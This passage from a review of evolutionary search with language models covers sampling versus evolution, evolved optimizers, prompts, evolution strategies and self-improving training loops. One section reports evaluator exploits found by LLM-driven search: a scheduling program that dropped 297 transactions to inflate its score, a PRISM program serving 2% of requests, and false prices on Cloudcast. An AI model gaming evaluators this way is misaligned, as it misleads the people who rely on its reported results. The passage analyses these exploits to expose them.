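| Transaction scheduling | 3–4% | 2–4% |
| PRISM | 0% | 0% |

With equal tokens, evolution was ahead of sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs of system and task, and sampling was slightly ahead on one. Evolution led by more than 5% on the other three pairs, all of which were on the Heilbronn problem.

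Counting tokens instead of programs made less difference than the paper's title suggests. Most of evolution's leads were already small when counted by programs, and the switch cut the average lead only from 9% to 7%, because extra samples brought little benefit. The last doubling of samples improved the best result by less than 1.5% on four tasks and by 3.6% on Cloudcast.

A 4% lead on circle packing is small but can still matter. It is about 0.1 in the sum of the radii, roughly 50 times the margin by which AlphaEvolve beat the previous record, so someone who wanted a new record would still have good reason to choose evolution with this model.

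The results also depend on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution led by 1–7% on circle packing and 17–26% on the Heilbronn problem, much as before. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, its average lead on Cloudcast, transaction scheduling and PRISM was 30%, compared with about 2% with GPT-5 mini. Gemini's lead on Cloudcast was 53–59%. The result for 12 of 15 pairs is therefore not a general estimate of what evolution adds.

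### How selection multiplies an evaluator's mistakes

The most dramatic score in the IBM studies was false, because the evaluator checked that the scheduled transactions were in a valid order but not that every transaction was included. The transaction-scheduling task has three workloads of 100 transactions, and the program must put each workload in an order that finishes quickly. The score is 1,000,000 / (1 + total time). The best program that scheduled everything produced schedules that took 227 units of time, for a score of 4,386. AdaEvolve's top program scheduled only one transaction in each workload and left out the other 297, which cut the time to 46 units and raised the score to 21,277, almost five times as high.

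Oved and colleagues report that two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with this trick. A researcher who picked one run at random would have had a 5% chance of seeing it, and one who picked three would have had about a 15% chance. Anyone who kept the best of all 40 would have been certain to report it. More runs make a mistake more likely to turn up, and keeping the highest score then puts the mistake at the top of the results.

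Evolution makes scoring mistakes more harmful because a program that exploits one becomes a parent. In the worst run, Oved and colleagues found that the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same trick, and more than a third of all candidates got the score it produced. Independent samples can exploit the same mistake, but they can't copy the trick from one another. When the researchers counted only schedules that included every transaction, AdaEvolve's score fell from 5 times to 1.02 times that of the best independent sample.

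The researchers found problems in three of the five evaluators. On PRISM, the evaluator accepted a program that served only 2% of requests, and in 22 of 120 runs the top-ranked program failed the researchers' check on served requests. On Cloudcast, a program could supply false prices for its own plan. The evaluators for the two mathematical tasks checked the finished answers directly, and the researchers found no such problems there.

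Random errors in scoring cause a similar problem. Gideoni and colleagues also tested searches for procedures that use a small language model several times to answer competition mathematics questions. Each procedure's score came from only 90 attempts at questions, so the search tended to select procedures that had scored well by luck. On the next year's questions, the winning procedures' accuracy dropped by more than 10%. The accuracy of a simple majority vote among repeated answers dropped by only about 5%, and the vote was more accurate than any of the winning procedures. Retesting the most promising procedures more times helped, and independent sampling then found one about as good as the majority vote.

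### Keeping only the best program

In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) reduced evolutionary search to a method that keeps only the best program so far and asks the model for 64 or 512 edits of it in each round. The method has no archive, islands or crossover.

On circle packing, this method did better than repeatedly editing the original program with the same number of requests. It also found the best single answer on the Erdős minimum-overlap problem, another of AlphaEvolve's test problems, though repeated sampling had a high average there. There was no clear difference on a problem about sets of whole numbers. With a 20-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, the method slightly beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing result after 14 rounds (7,168 programs), which took under five hours on eight graphics processors. Beck and colleagues ran each method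 only three times, and they gave the methods equal numbers of requests, not tokens.

This method is still evolution in its simplest form, like the single-survivor search on the switch panel. The results suggest that building on the winner helps, but that complicated rules for managing a population often don't.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar result in a larger test. They compared 30 designs across 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million programs. Their baseline was a search that always edits the best program. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no design that was reliably better. The most promising one edited a random earlier program 20% of the time and the best program otherwise. The full version of OpenEvolve ranked last. They didn't test independent sampling, so their results show only that the extra components added little to simple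 selection.

OpenEvolve also did poorly in a separate test by Gideoni and colleagues, which used different models from their main comparison. It failed to complete three of nine problems and scored 2.541 on circle packing, the same as a plain five-by-five grid of circles with one small circle in a gap.

If a very simple search does about as well as a complicated one, improving the search algorithm can't be a strong source of feedback on these tasks. Most of the gains would have to come from better models and better setups.

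### Problems that reward long chains of edits

This evidence is too limited to dismiss evolution. The token comparison stopped when the independent samples ran out, after 28 to 48 million tokens depending on the task. By then, Oved and colleagues had used only about a fifth of their evolutionary data. The evolutionary scores were still rising while sampling had almost levelled off, so evolution's lead would probably have grown. The models were also mostly small and cheap, and Gideoni and colleagues spent only $20 per problem. They expect their results to hold for much larger budgets, but their experiments can't confirm that.

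Results on the Heilbronn problem suggest that evolution is most useful when repeated edits keep improving a good program. Oved and colleagues give this as the reason for evolution's large lead on that problem. On their other tasks, a fresh attempt was nearly as good as an edit. The results of Gideoni and colleagues fit this pattern. On the Heilbronn problem, independent sampling reached only 0.0334, while the method that showed the model earlier programs matched AlphaEvolve's 0.0365.

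A simplified calculation shows why the number of steps needed to reach a good program matters. Suppose the program must get several separate things right, and a fresh attempt has a 50% chance of getting each one right. Suppose also that an edit has a 50% chance of fixing one remaining fault and otherwise does nothing. A fresh attempt uses 5,000 tokens and an edit uses 30,000.

| Things to get right | Average cost of independent sampling | Average cost of evolution |
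|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40,000 tokens | 95,000 tokens |
| 10 | 5,120,000 tokens | 305,000 tokens |

If a solution needs three things right and the model has an even chance of getting each one, one fresh attempt in eight succeeds, and sampling takes less compute than evolution. With ten things to get right, only one attempt in 1,024 succeeds. An evolutionary search would start with five faults on average and need about ten edits to fix them, which would take about 17 times less compute than sampling. Evolution should therefore help most when a solution needs more improvements than the model can make at once and each one raises the score.

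A stronger model can make more of the improvements in one attempt. If the chance of getting each improvement right rose from 50% to 90%, getting all ten right would take about three fresh attempts on average, and sampling would again take less compute than evolution. Evolution would still be useful, but for harder problems.

AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system for mathematical proofs, has a basic version in which language models write proofs and get feedback from a program that checks them. The full version adds evolutionary search and a specialized prover. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, both versions solved easier problems at high rates, and the full version did better on the hardest ones, though its advantage could shrink as language models improve. Some of that advantage may come from the specialized prover rather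 than evolutionary search.

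## How evolutionary search improves learned models

Gradients adjust a model's parameters, but people usually decide everything else, including how the layers connect, which rule turns gradients into steps, how large the steps are and what code runs on the chips. An evolutionary search can make these choices instead. It can also rewrite a trained model's prompt, merge several models or change the parameters directly. The compute needed for each trial varies enormously, because a prompt can be tested by checking a few of the model's answers, while an architecture may need a whole training run.

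### Architectures

An architecture is the arrangement of operations and connections in a neural network. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real et al., Google, 2019) evolved the architecture of small building blocks that a full network repeats many times. The search kept a population of 100 candidates. In each step, it drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate one, changed one operation or connection in the copy and trained the resulting network. It then removed the oldest candidate, even if it was the most accurate.

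Two training runs of the same design can end with different accuracies. Removing the oldest designs prevents one lucky run from keeping a design in the population for good, because a design lasts only if its descendants also train well. The search trained about 20,000 small networks to find its best design, AmoebaNet-A. After the researchers enlarged it, AmoebaNet-A reached 83.9% accuracy on the ImageNet image-recognition test, a record at the time.

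### Optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. The usual choice for language models, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, treated the optimizer as a short program and evolved it, starting from AdamW. After some simplification by hand, the result was Lion, which needs only the average gradient, *m*. If *g* is the current gradient and *β* a number between 0 and 1, the main part of its rule is:

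new parameter = old parameter − step size × sign(*βm* + (1 − *β*)*g*)

The sign is +1 or −1, so every parameter moves up or down by the same amount. Lion uses less memory than AdamW, and Chen and colleagues claimed that it also gave better results on a wide range of tasks.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared Lion and nine other optimizers with AdamW, and found that earlier papers had tested new optimizers against a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate (the step size) in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Most of the papers it lists had claimed a speedup of 1.4 to 2 times for a new optimizer, so poor tuning of AdamW could explain even a claimed doubling.

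Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately to make the comparison fair. They changed one setting at a time, kept each change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. Copying AdamW's settings would have put Lion at a disadvantage, because Lion worked best with about six times as much weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the parameters. Wen and colleagues then measured how much data AdamW needed to reach the same loss as each of the other optimizers. If AdamW needed 14 billion tokens to reach the loss another optimizer reached with 10 billion, that optimizer's speedup was 1.4.

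That was also the largest speedup they found. The best optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, where they no longer improved average benchmark scores. For 7 billion parameters, curves fitted to these results predicted that Muon, one of the fastest on small models, would do slightly worse than AdamW. Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes faster, but it fell further behind as the models grew. People designed all of the fastest optimizers, which treat a layer's parameters as a matrix instead of one by one.

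This is a problem for any search over training methods. Testing thousands of candidates is practical only on small models, and results on a small model can be a poor guide to results on a large one. Wen and colleagues tested models only up to 1.2 billion parameters, so their results don't show what happens at the size of the largest current models, but the trend up to that point is discouraging.

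### Training settings

Settings such as the learning rate matter a lot, and the best value often changes during training. People usually test several values in separate runs and throw away all but the best run. Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, lets the runs share their progress:

```
1  start many networks with different settings
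2  train each network for a while
3  score every network
4  overwrite the worst networks with copies of the best
5  change the settings of each copy slightly
6  go back to line 2 until training ends
```

Suppose four networks train for an hour with learning rates of 0.1, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.003, and score 20, 55, 60 and 40. The network that scored 20 copies the parameters and learning rate of the network that scored 60, and a random change then raises its learning rate from 0.01 to 0.012. It doesn't have to start again, because the copied parameters already reflect an hour of good training. Over many rounds, the surviving networks follow a changing schedule of learning rates that nobody had to specify in advance.

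With enough machines, population-based training takes about as long as one ordinary training run, although the total computing grows with the number of models trained. In tests on DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game environments, Jaderberg and colleagues used it to raise a learning agent's average score from 93% to 106% of human performance. Waymo later used the method for its self-driving cars.

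The method can favor settings that improve performance at first but hurt it later. For example, lowering the learning rate often brings a quick improvement but slows further learning. Wen and colleagues saw a related problem with optimizers, whose ranking could change more than once during training. Discarding the worst-performing networks every hour may therefore eliminate the one that would have performed best by the end of training.

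### Prompts

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) evolves the prompts of systems that call a language model one or more times. In each cycle, the search picks a parent prompt and runs it on a small batch of tasks. A language model then reads the record of the run, including the reasoning, tool outputs and error messages, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. The new prompt joins the population if it scores better than its parent on the same batch.

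In one case, the system had to search for a second document after reading a summary of the first. The starting prompt contained only an instruction to produce a query. The evolved prompt added that the query should target information missing from the first document. For instance, if the summary gave the population of a small parish and the question was about the whole region, the query should name the region.

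GEPA chooses which prompts to edit by their scores on individual tasks instead of their average score. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only task 4, and prompt C solves tasks 1 and 2. GEPA drops C because A solves everything that C does. It then picks A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each is best. A search that always edited the prompt with the best average would never pick B, even though B contains the only approach that works on task 4.

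On four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points, while a version that always edited the best prompt raised it by 6.1. Gupta and colleagues had found no such advantage for populations over simple selection in program search. The results probably differ because a prompt has to work on many tasks, so several prompts can each be best on some of them, while a circle packing has only one score.

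Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. Qwen3 8B averaged 45.2 across six benchmarks with its original prompts, 48.9 after GRPO and 54.9 with GEPA's prompts. GRPO did better on one benchmark, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, but only by about two of its 30 problems (38% against 32%).

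GEPA reportedly needed up to 35 times fewer attempts at tasks than GRPO. That figure comes from the most favorable benchmark and counts only the attempts made until GEPA found its best prompt. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on every benchmark, while GEPA's full search used 1,839 to 7,051, or about 3 to 13 times fewer.

The evolved prompts also helped a different model. Prompts evolved with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. People can therefore keep some of the benefit when they replace the model, which they can't do with changes to its parameters.

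However, a better prompt may raise accuracy partly by preventing misunderstandings rather than by improving reasoning. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the search to look for prompts that described the task correctly but lowered accuracy. One prompt, which mixed instructions with trivia about honey and dolphins, cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's responses ended with the literal placeholder for the final answer instead of an actual answer.

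### Merged models

Developers can sometimes average two models that started as copies of the same model, even after training them for different purposes, because their parameters still roughly correspond. If a parameter is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other, an even mixture sets it to 0.4. But an even mixture is rarely best, and the best proportions can differ from layer to layer.

In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba and colleagues (2025) at Sakana AI evolved the proportions in which models' parameters are mixed, scoring each mixture on sample questions. They also evolved the order in which data passes through layers taken from different models. In one experiment, they combined a Japanese language model with two models trained for mathematics. By mixing parameters alone, they produced a model that solved 52% of a set of mathematics problems in Japanese, compared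 with 30% for the best of the three originals. The merging needed no gradients, but it relied on skills the three models had already learned in training.

### Changing the parameters directly

Evolution can also replace gradients altogether. The method is called evolution strategies. It makes *N* copies of the model, adds random noise to the parameters of each copy, and scores the copies. It then estimates the direction that raises the score:

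estimated gradient = (1 / *Nσ*) × sum of *ε*ᵢ × *f*(*θ* + *σε*ᵢ)

Here *θ* is the list of current parameters, *ε*ᵢ is the list of random numbers for copy *i*, *σ* is the noise scale, and *f* is the score. The estimate is the average of the lists of random numbers, each weighted by its copy's score, divided by *σ*.

The earlier model has one parameter *w* and a loss of (*w* − 3)², and its score here is the loss with a minus sign. Suppose *w* = 0, the noise scale is 0.1, and the two random numbers are +1 and −1. The copies then have *w* = 0.1 and *w* = −0.1, and they score −8.41 and −9.61. The weighted sum is −8.41 + 9.61 = 1.2, and dividing by 2 × 0.1 gives 6. Calculus gives the same slope, but this method needed only two scores, so it works even if the score isn't smooth or the model uses only whole numbers.

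Most researchers thought that evolution strategies couldn't work on language models, because a few random changes cover almost none of the possible directions in a model with billions of parameters. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) applied the method to every parameter of models with up to 8 billion parameters. It used only 30 noisy copies of the model per step, whereas earlier studies had used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. One explanation is that only a few directions have much effect on the score of an already trained model, so the search doesn't need to explore every direction.

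Qiu and colleagues saved memory by storing only the random seed for each copy. The computer can regenerate the noise from the seed, add it to the model one layer at a time, run the test and then subtract the noise. They also rescaled the scores in each round to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and included the division by *σ* in the learning rate.

They tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Evolution strategies beat GRPO on all seven models. But Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same code for evolution strategies with a different version of GRPO and got the opposite result:

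| Countdown accuracy | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The GRPO scores differ far more between the two studies than the scores for evolution strategies. As with AdamW, much of the apparent lead of evolution strategies may have come from a weak baseline, although the studies could also differ in how they measured accuracy. Abdi and colleagues found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by no more than three or four points. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found evolution strategies ahead by 1.5 to 5.2 points on all four of their tasks when run for 300 steps. The two methods seem roughly equal on single tasks.

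### The cost of random noise

Noise for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs consists of about 16.8 million random numbers, and each copy of the model needs its own set. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called EGGROLL that needs fewer random numbers and less computation. In its simplest form, EGGROLL draws one list of 4,096 random numbers for the inputs and another for the outputs, then multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. This produces all 16.8 million noise values from only 8,192 random numbers. All the copies can then share the main calculation with the original parameters, and each adds only a correction that takes little computation.

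With large populations and models of billions of parameters, EGGROLL trained about 100 times as fast as ordinary evolution strategies. Each copy's noise is simpler than fully random noise, but the update adds up noise from many copies, so the result isn't limited to simple patterns. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that for a layer 4,096 wide, the simpler noise adds only about 0.1% to the random error, at least where the score changes almost linearly. They also found a way to test each random change once instead of in a plus-and-minus pair. Given equal time, their version did better in 11 of 14 tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters and was never significantly worse.

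Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown and reached 35% accuracy, compared with 23% for GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. The model was an RWKV, a design that needs little memory for each answer, so EGGROLL could produce 1,024 answers at once while GRPO could produce only 64. On Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design, the two methods did about equally well.

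Training a language model from scratch is much harder for evolution. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small one that used only whole numbers, with populations of up to 1,048,576. It predicted text better than a transformer of similar shape trained with gradients (3.40 against 3.58 bits per byte, where lower is better), but the largest run took about 180 times as many processor-hours. The two models also had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Evolution strategies might be worth the extra computation when data is scarce or gradients don't exist, but they don't reduce the computation needed to train a language model.

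### Forgetting

Training with evolution strategies can also damage abilities the model already had. When Abdi and colleagues trained a model this way on Countdown, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by about 10% from its best value. Most of the gain on Countdown came in the first 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

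Hoy and colleagues found an explanation in how far the parameters move. Most directions have no effect on the task, so the scores there are just noise and the parameters wander at random. If *α* is the learning rate, *d* the number of parameters, *T* the number of steps and *N* the number of copies, the expected distance of this random walk is:

distance = √(*α*²*dT* / *N*)

They trained a model with about 4 billion parameters on four tasks in a row, using 100 steps per task, 30 copies and a learning rate of 0.00075. Putting these numbers into the formula gives almost exactly the distances they measured:

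| Distance from the original model after training on | Formula | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.2 |
| Chemistry | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.8 |

Nearly all the movement under evolution strategies is therefore random, and only a small part improves performance on the task. A population 100 times as large would make the random walk a tenth as long, but each step would need 100 times as many tests.

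Evolution strategies harmed some of the model's abilities but not others. After training on all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and risen slightly to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. With 300 steps per task instead of 100, evolution strategies did better on each task alone, but training on the tasks in sequence clearly lowered performance on the earlier ones. This forgetting is a serious obstacle to compounding, because a gain on one task builds on earlier gains only if the model keeps them.

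### Training code and chips

Evolutionary search can also speed up the software that trains a model without changing the model itself. AlphaEvolve is the most direct example, because the language models that propose its edits benefit from the result. Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2025 that it had sped up by 23% a kernel (a small routine that does one heavy calculation on a chip) that multiplies large matrices during the training of Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the matrices into blocks, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also reduced the time needed to optimize a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

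AlphaEvolve sped up another kernel, a version of FlashAttention, by up to 32.5%. This kernel handles attention, the step in which a transformer relates the pieces of its input to one another. AlphaEvolve also wrote a scheduling rule for Google's data centers that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing worldwide, and it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips (TPUs). Google reported these results itself, and outsiders can't inspect the systems involved.

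Novikov and colleagues reported that by May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said one of its circuit designs had been built into the chip, but Google didn't say how much faster this made it. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache (fast temporary storage), work that had previously taken people months.

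Some results outside Google's own infrastructure were much larger. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. AlphaEvolve also improved a neural network that plans the flow of electricity through a grid, raising its share of workable solutions from 14% to over 88%. Google's engineers had presumably already optimized Gemini's training heavily, which left less room for improvement.

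The gap between a 23% speedup and a 1% saving follows from Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a part of a job takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, then:

new time / old time = (1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*

Google didn't publish the kernel's share of training time, but the formula gives roughly 5%. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves about 19% of its own time, and if that amounts to 1% of training time, the kernel's share was about 0.01 / 0.19, or 5%. Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would therefore have saved only about 5% of training time. The same limit applies to FlashAttention. If attention took 10% of a model's running time, the 32.5% speedup would save about 2.5% of the total.

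A 1% saving is also small compared with the usual pace of progress. A tripling of algorithmic efficiency every year is within the range of published estimates for language models. If cuts in training time count as efficiency gains, matching that pace would take about 109 separate 1% cuts a year, or about two a week, since 0.99¹⁰⁹ is about one third.

Faster kernels alone could hardly triple training efficiency every year. If every part of the training code got the same 23% speedup, training would run only 1.23 times as fast, and the next year's gain would have to come from code that the search had already improved. To keep up that pace, evolutionary search would also have to find better architectures, optimizers and training methods, which take much more compute to test at full size than a kernel does.

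## What happens when a model is trained on what its own search finds

There is a cheaper way to turn a search into a better model than testing new architectures or optimizers at full size. An evolutionary search leaves behind thousands of scored programs, and the language model that wrote them can train on the results. The trained model then runs the next search:

```
1  the model writes and edits candidates
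2  the evaluator scores them, and selection keeps the better ones
3  the model trains on a selection of the results
4  go back to line 1 with the trained model
```

If a better model finds better programs, and better programs make better training data, each round of search and training should help the next. Researchers can test this by giving every round the same amount of compute and comparing the gains. Gains of 4, 5 and 6 points would be a sign of compounding, gains of 5, 5 and 5 would be steady progress, and gains of 8, 4 and 2 would mean that progress is levelling off.

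A loop can also seem to improve a model more than it does. More rounds mean more search, so the model should be compared with a copy that gets the same total compute but isn't trained on what the search finds. Some of the gain may also come from other models' data or people's advice added partway through. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), which proposes general laws for self-improving systems, therefore recommends reporting two numbers with every result, one for what the system amplified and one for what it imported.

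### SOAR on ARC puzzles

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) reports the experiment closest to this test, which ran a system called SOAR on the ARC puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. SOAR writes the rule as a Python program. In each round, its language model writes 3,000 programs per puzzle and then makes 3,000 edits, mostly to programs that already get some of the examples right. SOAR then chooses the answer by a vote among the programs' outputs, giving more weight to the more accurate programs.

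At first, the search solves only a minority of the puzzles, so correct programs alone would make a small training set. SOAR therefore also trains on failed programs. For example, if a program mirrors a grid it was meant to rotate, it correctly solves a different puzzle whose examples show mirrored grids. SOAR creates that puzzle and trains on it, with the program as the solution. It keeps up to 50 such training examples for each original puzzle, half from the best programs and half from the worst.

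With a 14-billion-parameter model and 3,000 samples per puzzle, this training raised the share of training puzzles solved from 29.3% to 36.5%. Training on correct programs alone raised it to 34.7%. When the model also trained on its successful edits, its first attempts improved further, to 39.8%.

Pourcel and colleagues ran four rounds on 400 training puzzles with five models, which ended up solving 19 to 27 percentage points more of them. Scores on 400 separate test puzzles make it possible to divide the gain into stages:

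| Test puzzles solved | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B | 123B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with the original model | 14.3% | 19.9% | 25.3% | 25.6% | 26.3% |
| After training on the model's own data | 19.9% | 24.5% | 28.0% | 34.6% | 28.5% |
| After training on data from all five models | 33.0% | 39.1% | 41.1% | 39.8% | 40.1% |
| After two more rounds on the test puzzles | 36.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 44.9% | 45.5% |

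For four of the five models, the largest gain came from pooling the models' data. Training on its own data gave a model only 2 to 9 points, so much of SOAR's headline gain depends on data from other models. The pooled data also covered more rounds, which may account for part of the gain from pooling.

The last two rounds together added 3 to 5 points. They aren't directly comparable with the earlier rounds, because SOAR had no correct answers to check against on the test puzzles and trained the model only to write new programs, not to edit existing ones.

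By the test above, SOAR levels off. Pourcel and colleagues report that the gains diminish over time, though they show the individual training rounds only as a graph. Every round had the same limit of 6,000 attempts per puzzle, but the search stopped early on puzzles with many apparent solutions, so later rounds may have used somewhat less compute. That probably explains little of the slowdown, since the reduction was on puzzles the model could already solve. The models had not run out of puzzles either, because each still failed more than half of the test set.

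But training the model improves results more than extra search does. The untrained 7B model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle. Pourcel and colleagues gave it 12,600 attempts, to match the compute that SOAR uses for its first search, training and second search, and SOAR still did far better. The training used only about 5% as much compute as a round of search. Training on search results can therefore improve performance after more search stops helping, but each round of training adds less than the one before.

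### Recombining partial answers

A loop like this can't start if the search finds nothing to learn from. GRPO has this problem because it reinforces above-average answers, and when every answer to a question fails, none is above average. In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that this happened to 93% of the groups of answers when they trained small models on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several documents.

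Bidirectional Evolutionary Search (BES) uses evolution to build better training examples. It keeps a population of partial answers. Besides extending them, it can merge two answers, delete a weak step, move a step from one answer into another, or join the beginning of one answer to the end of another.

At the same time, BES works backwards from the goal. The model divides the problem into smaller goals and BES checks each answer against them, which provides partial credit. If *α* is a number between 0 and 1, the score for a goal is:

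score = *α* × result for the goal itself + (1 − *α*) × average score of its sub-goals

Suppose *α* is 0.5 and a problem has two sub-goals. An answer that fails overall but meets one sub-goal scores 0.25. BES also scores pairs of answers, counting a sub-goal as met if either answer meets it. Two answers that each meet a different sub-goal therefore score 0.5 as a pair, so the search is likely to choose them as parents.

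Xu and colleagues also argue that recombination can reach answers that sampling rarely does. In 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, almost every sequence has about 900 heads. Similarly, almost all long answers sampled from a language model have a probability close to a typical value. Under certain assumptions, the chance of a sample falling outside a narrow band around that value shrinks exponentially with the length of the answer. An answer spliced from two independent samples can fall outside the band much more easily, because the model would rarely have continued the first part with the second.

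For example, suppose a model starts with approach A half the time and approach B the other half. When it starts with A, it switches to B's ending once in 10,000 attempts. If the solution needs A's beginning and B's ending, sampling will produce it about once in 20,000 attempts. Joining the beginning of one random answer to the end of another will produce it about once in four attempts.

Most improbable answers are wrong, so the method depends on the checks. Xu and colleagues tested this on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Without the backward search, BES did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, or worse. Removing the recombination also lowered performance, but by less.

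On MuSiQue, they compared BES with plain GRPO and with two methods that extend answers along a branching tree. They also tested the trained models on Bamboogle, a set of questions from a different source:

| Accuracy | MuSiQue, 3B model | Bamboogle, 3B model | MuSiQue, 8B model | Bamboogle, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.0% | 24.0% | 6.6% | 22.4% |
| GRPO | 2.1% | 16.8% | 5.6% | 20.0% |
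| Tree-GRPO | 3.9% | 23.2% | 7.5% | 28.8% |
| GRPO with Monte Carlo tree search | 4.3% | 18.4% | 6.9% | 29.6% |
| GRPO with BES | 9.1% | 30.4% | 10.7% | 35.5% |

BES more than doubled the 3B model's accuracy on MuSiQue, but the model still got nine out of ten questions wrong. The Bamboogle results are less certain because their standard errors are about 4 points. The 3B model's gain of 6.4 points could be luck, but the 8B model's gain of 13.1 points probably isn't.

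Plain GRPO made both models worse. The 3B model learned to search less, going from 1.62 searches per question to 0.84, which is a problem on questions that need several documents.

A BES training step took 309 seconds, compared with 64 for plain GRPO, so the comparison isn't at equal compute. But a step with Monte Carlo tree search took 382 seconds, and that method barely improved on the untrained 3B model. The way BES builds and selects answers must therefore account for much of its advantage.

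These accuracies come from finished training runs and aren't broken down by round. On the logic puzzles, Xu and colleagues plot accuracy over time, and BES kept improving through four passes over the training problems while the ordinary methods hardly improved. This is good evidence that recombination can produce gains when the training loop has stalled, but it doesn't show whether those gains grow as training continues.

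### Training on one open problem

The same loop can run on a single problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which keeps training the model while it searches for one record-breaking solution. Each step produces 512 attempts in eight groups, each group starting from an earlier solution, and the model then trains on all 512. A full run has 50 steps, or 25,600 attempts, and costs about $500 with an openly available 120-billion-parameter model.

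Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes the average score, but setting a record takes only one excellent answer. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt in proportion to e^(*βR*), where *R* is its score and *β* controls how strongly the best attempts dominate. With *β* = 20 and scores of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, the best attempt gets 86% of the weight. The system adjusts *β* during training because a high value makes early training unstable and a low one leaves too little to learn from late in the run.

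The size of the improvement varied a lot between problems. On one type of graphics processor, TTT-Discover wrote a kernel that ran in 2,198 microseconds, less than half the best human entry's 4,531. On the Erdős minimum-overlap problem, it lowered the best known bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876, about 0.01%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared each run with 25,600 independent samples from the untrained model. Their graph of a kernel run shows the solutions getting faster and eventually passing the human record, but it includes only four of the 50 steps, too few to tell whether the gains grew or shrank.

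TTT-Discover aims to solve one problem, so it can succeed even if the trained model is bad at others. But compounding depends heavily on the model's skill at other problems, because if what it learned is useless on the next one, work on that problem has to start from scratch.

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested for such carry-over. The system combines an AlphaEvolve-style archive with reinforcement learning, and an 8-billion-parameter model was enough to pack 26 circles slightly better than AlphaEvolve had (a sum of radii of 2.63598 against 2.63586). The system also beat AlphaEvolve with the model's parameters frozen, so the record didn't depend on training. But across two models and four problems, training consistently gave better results than search alone.

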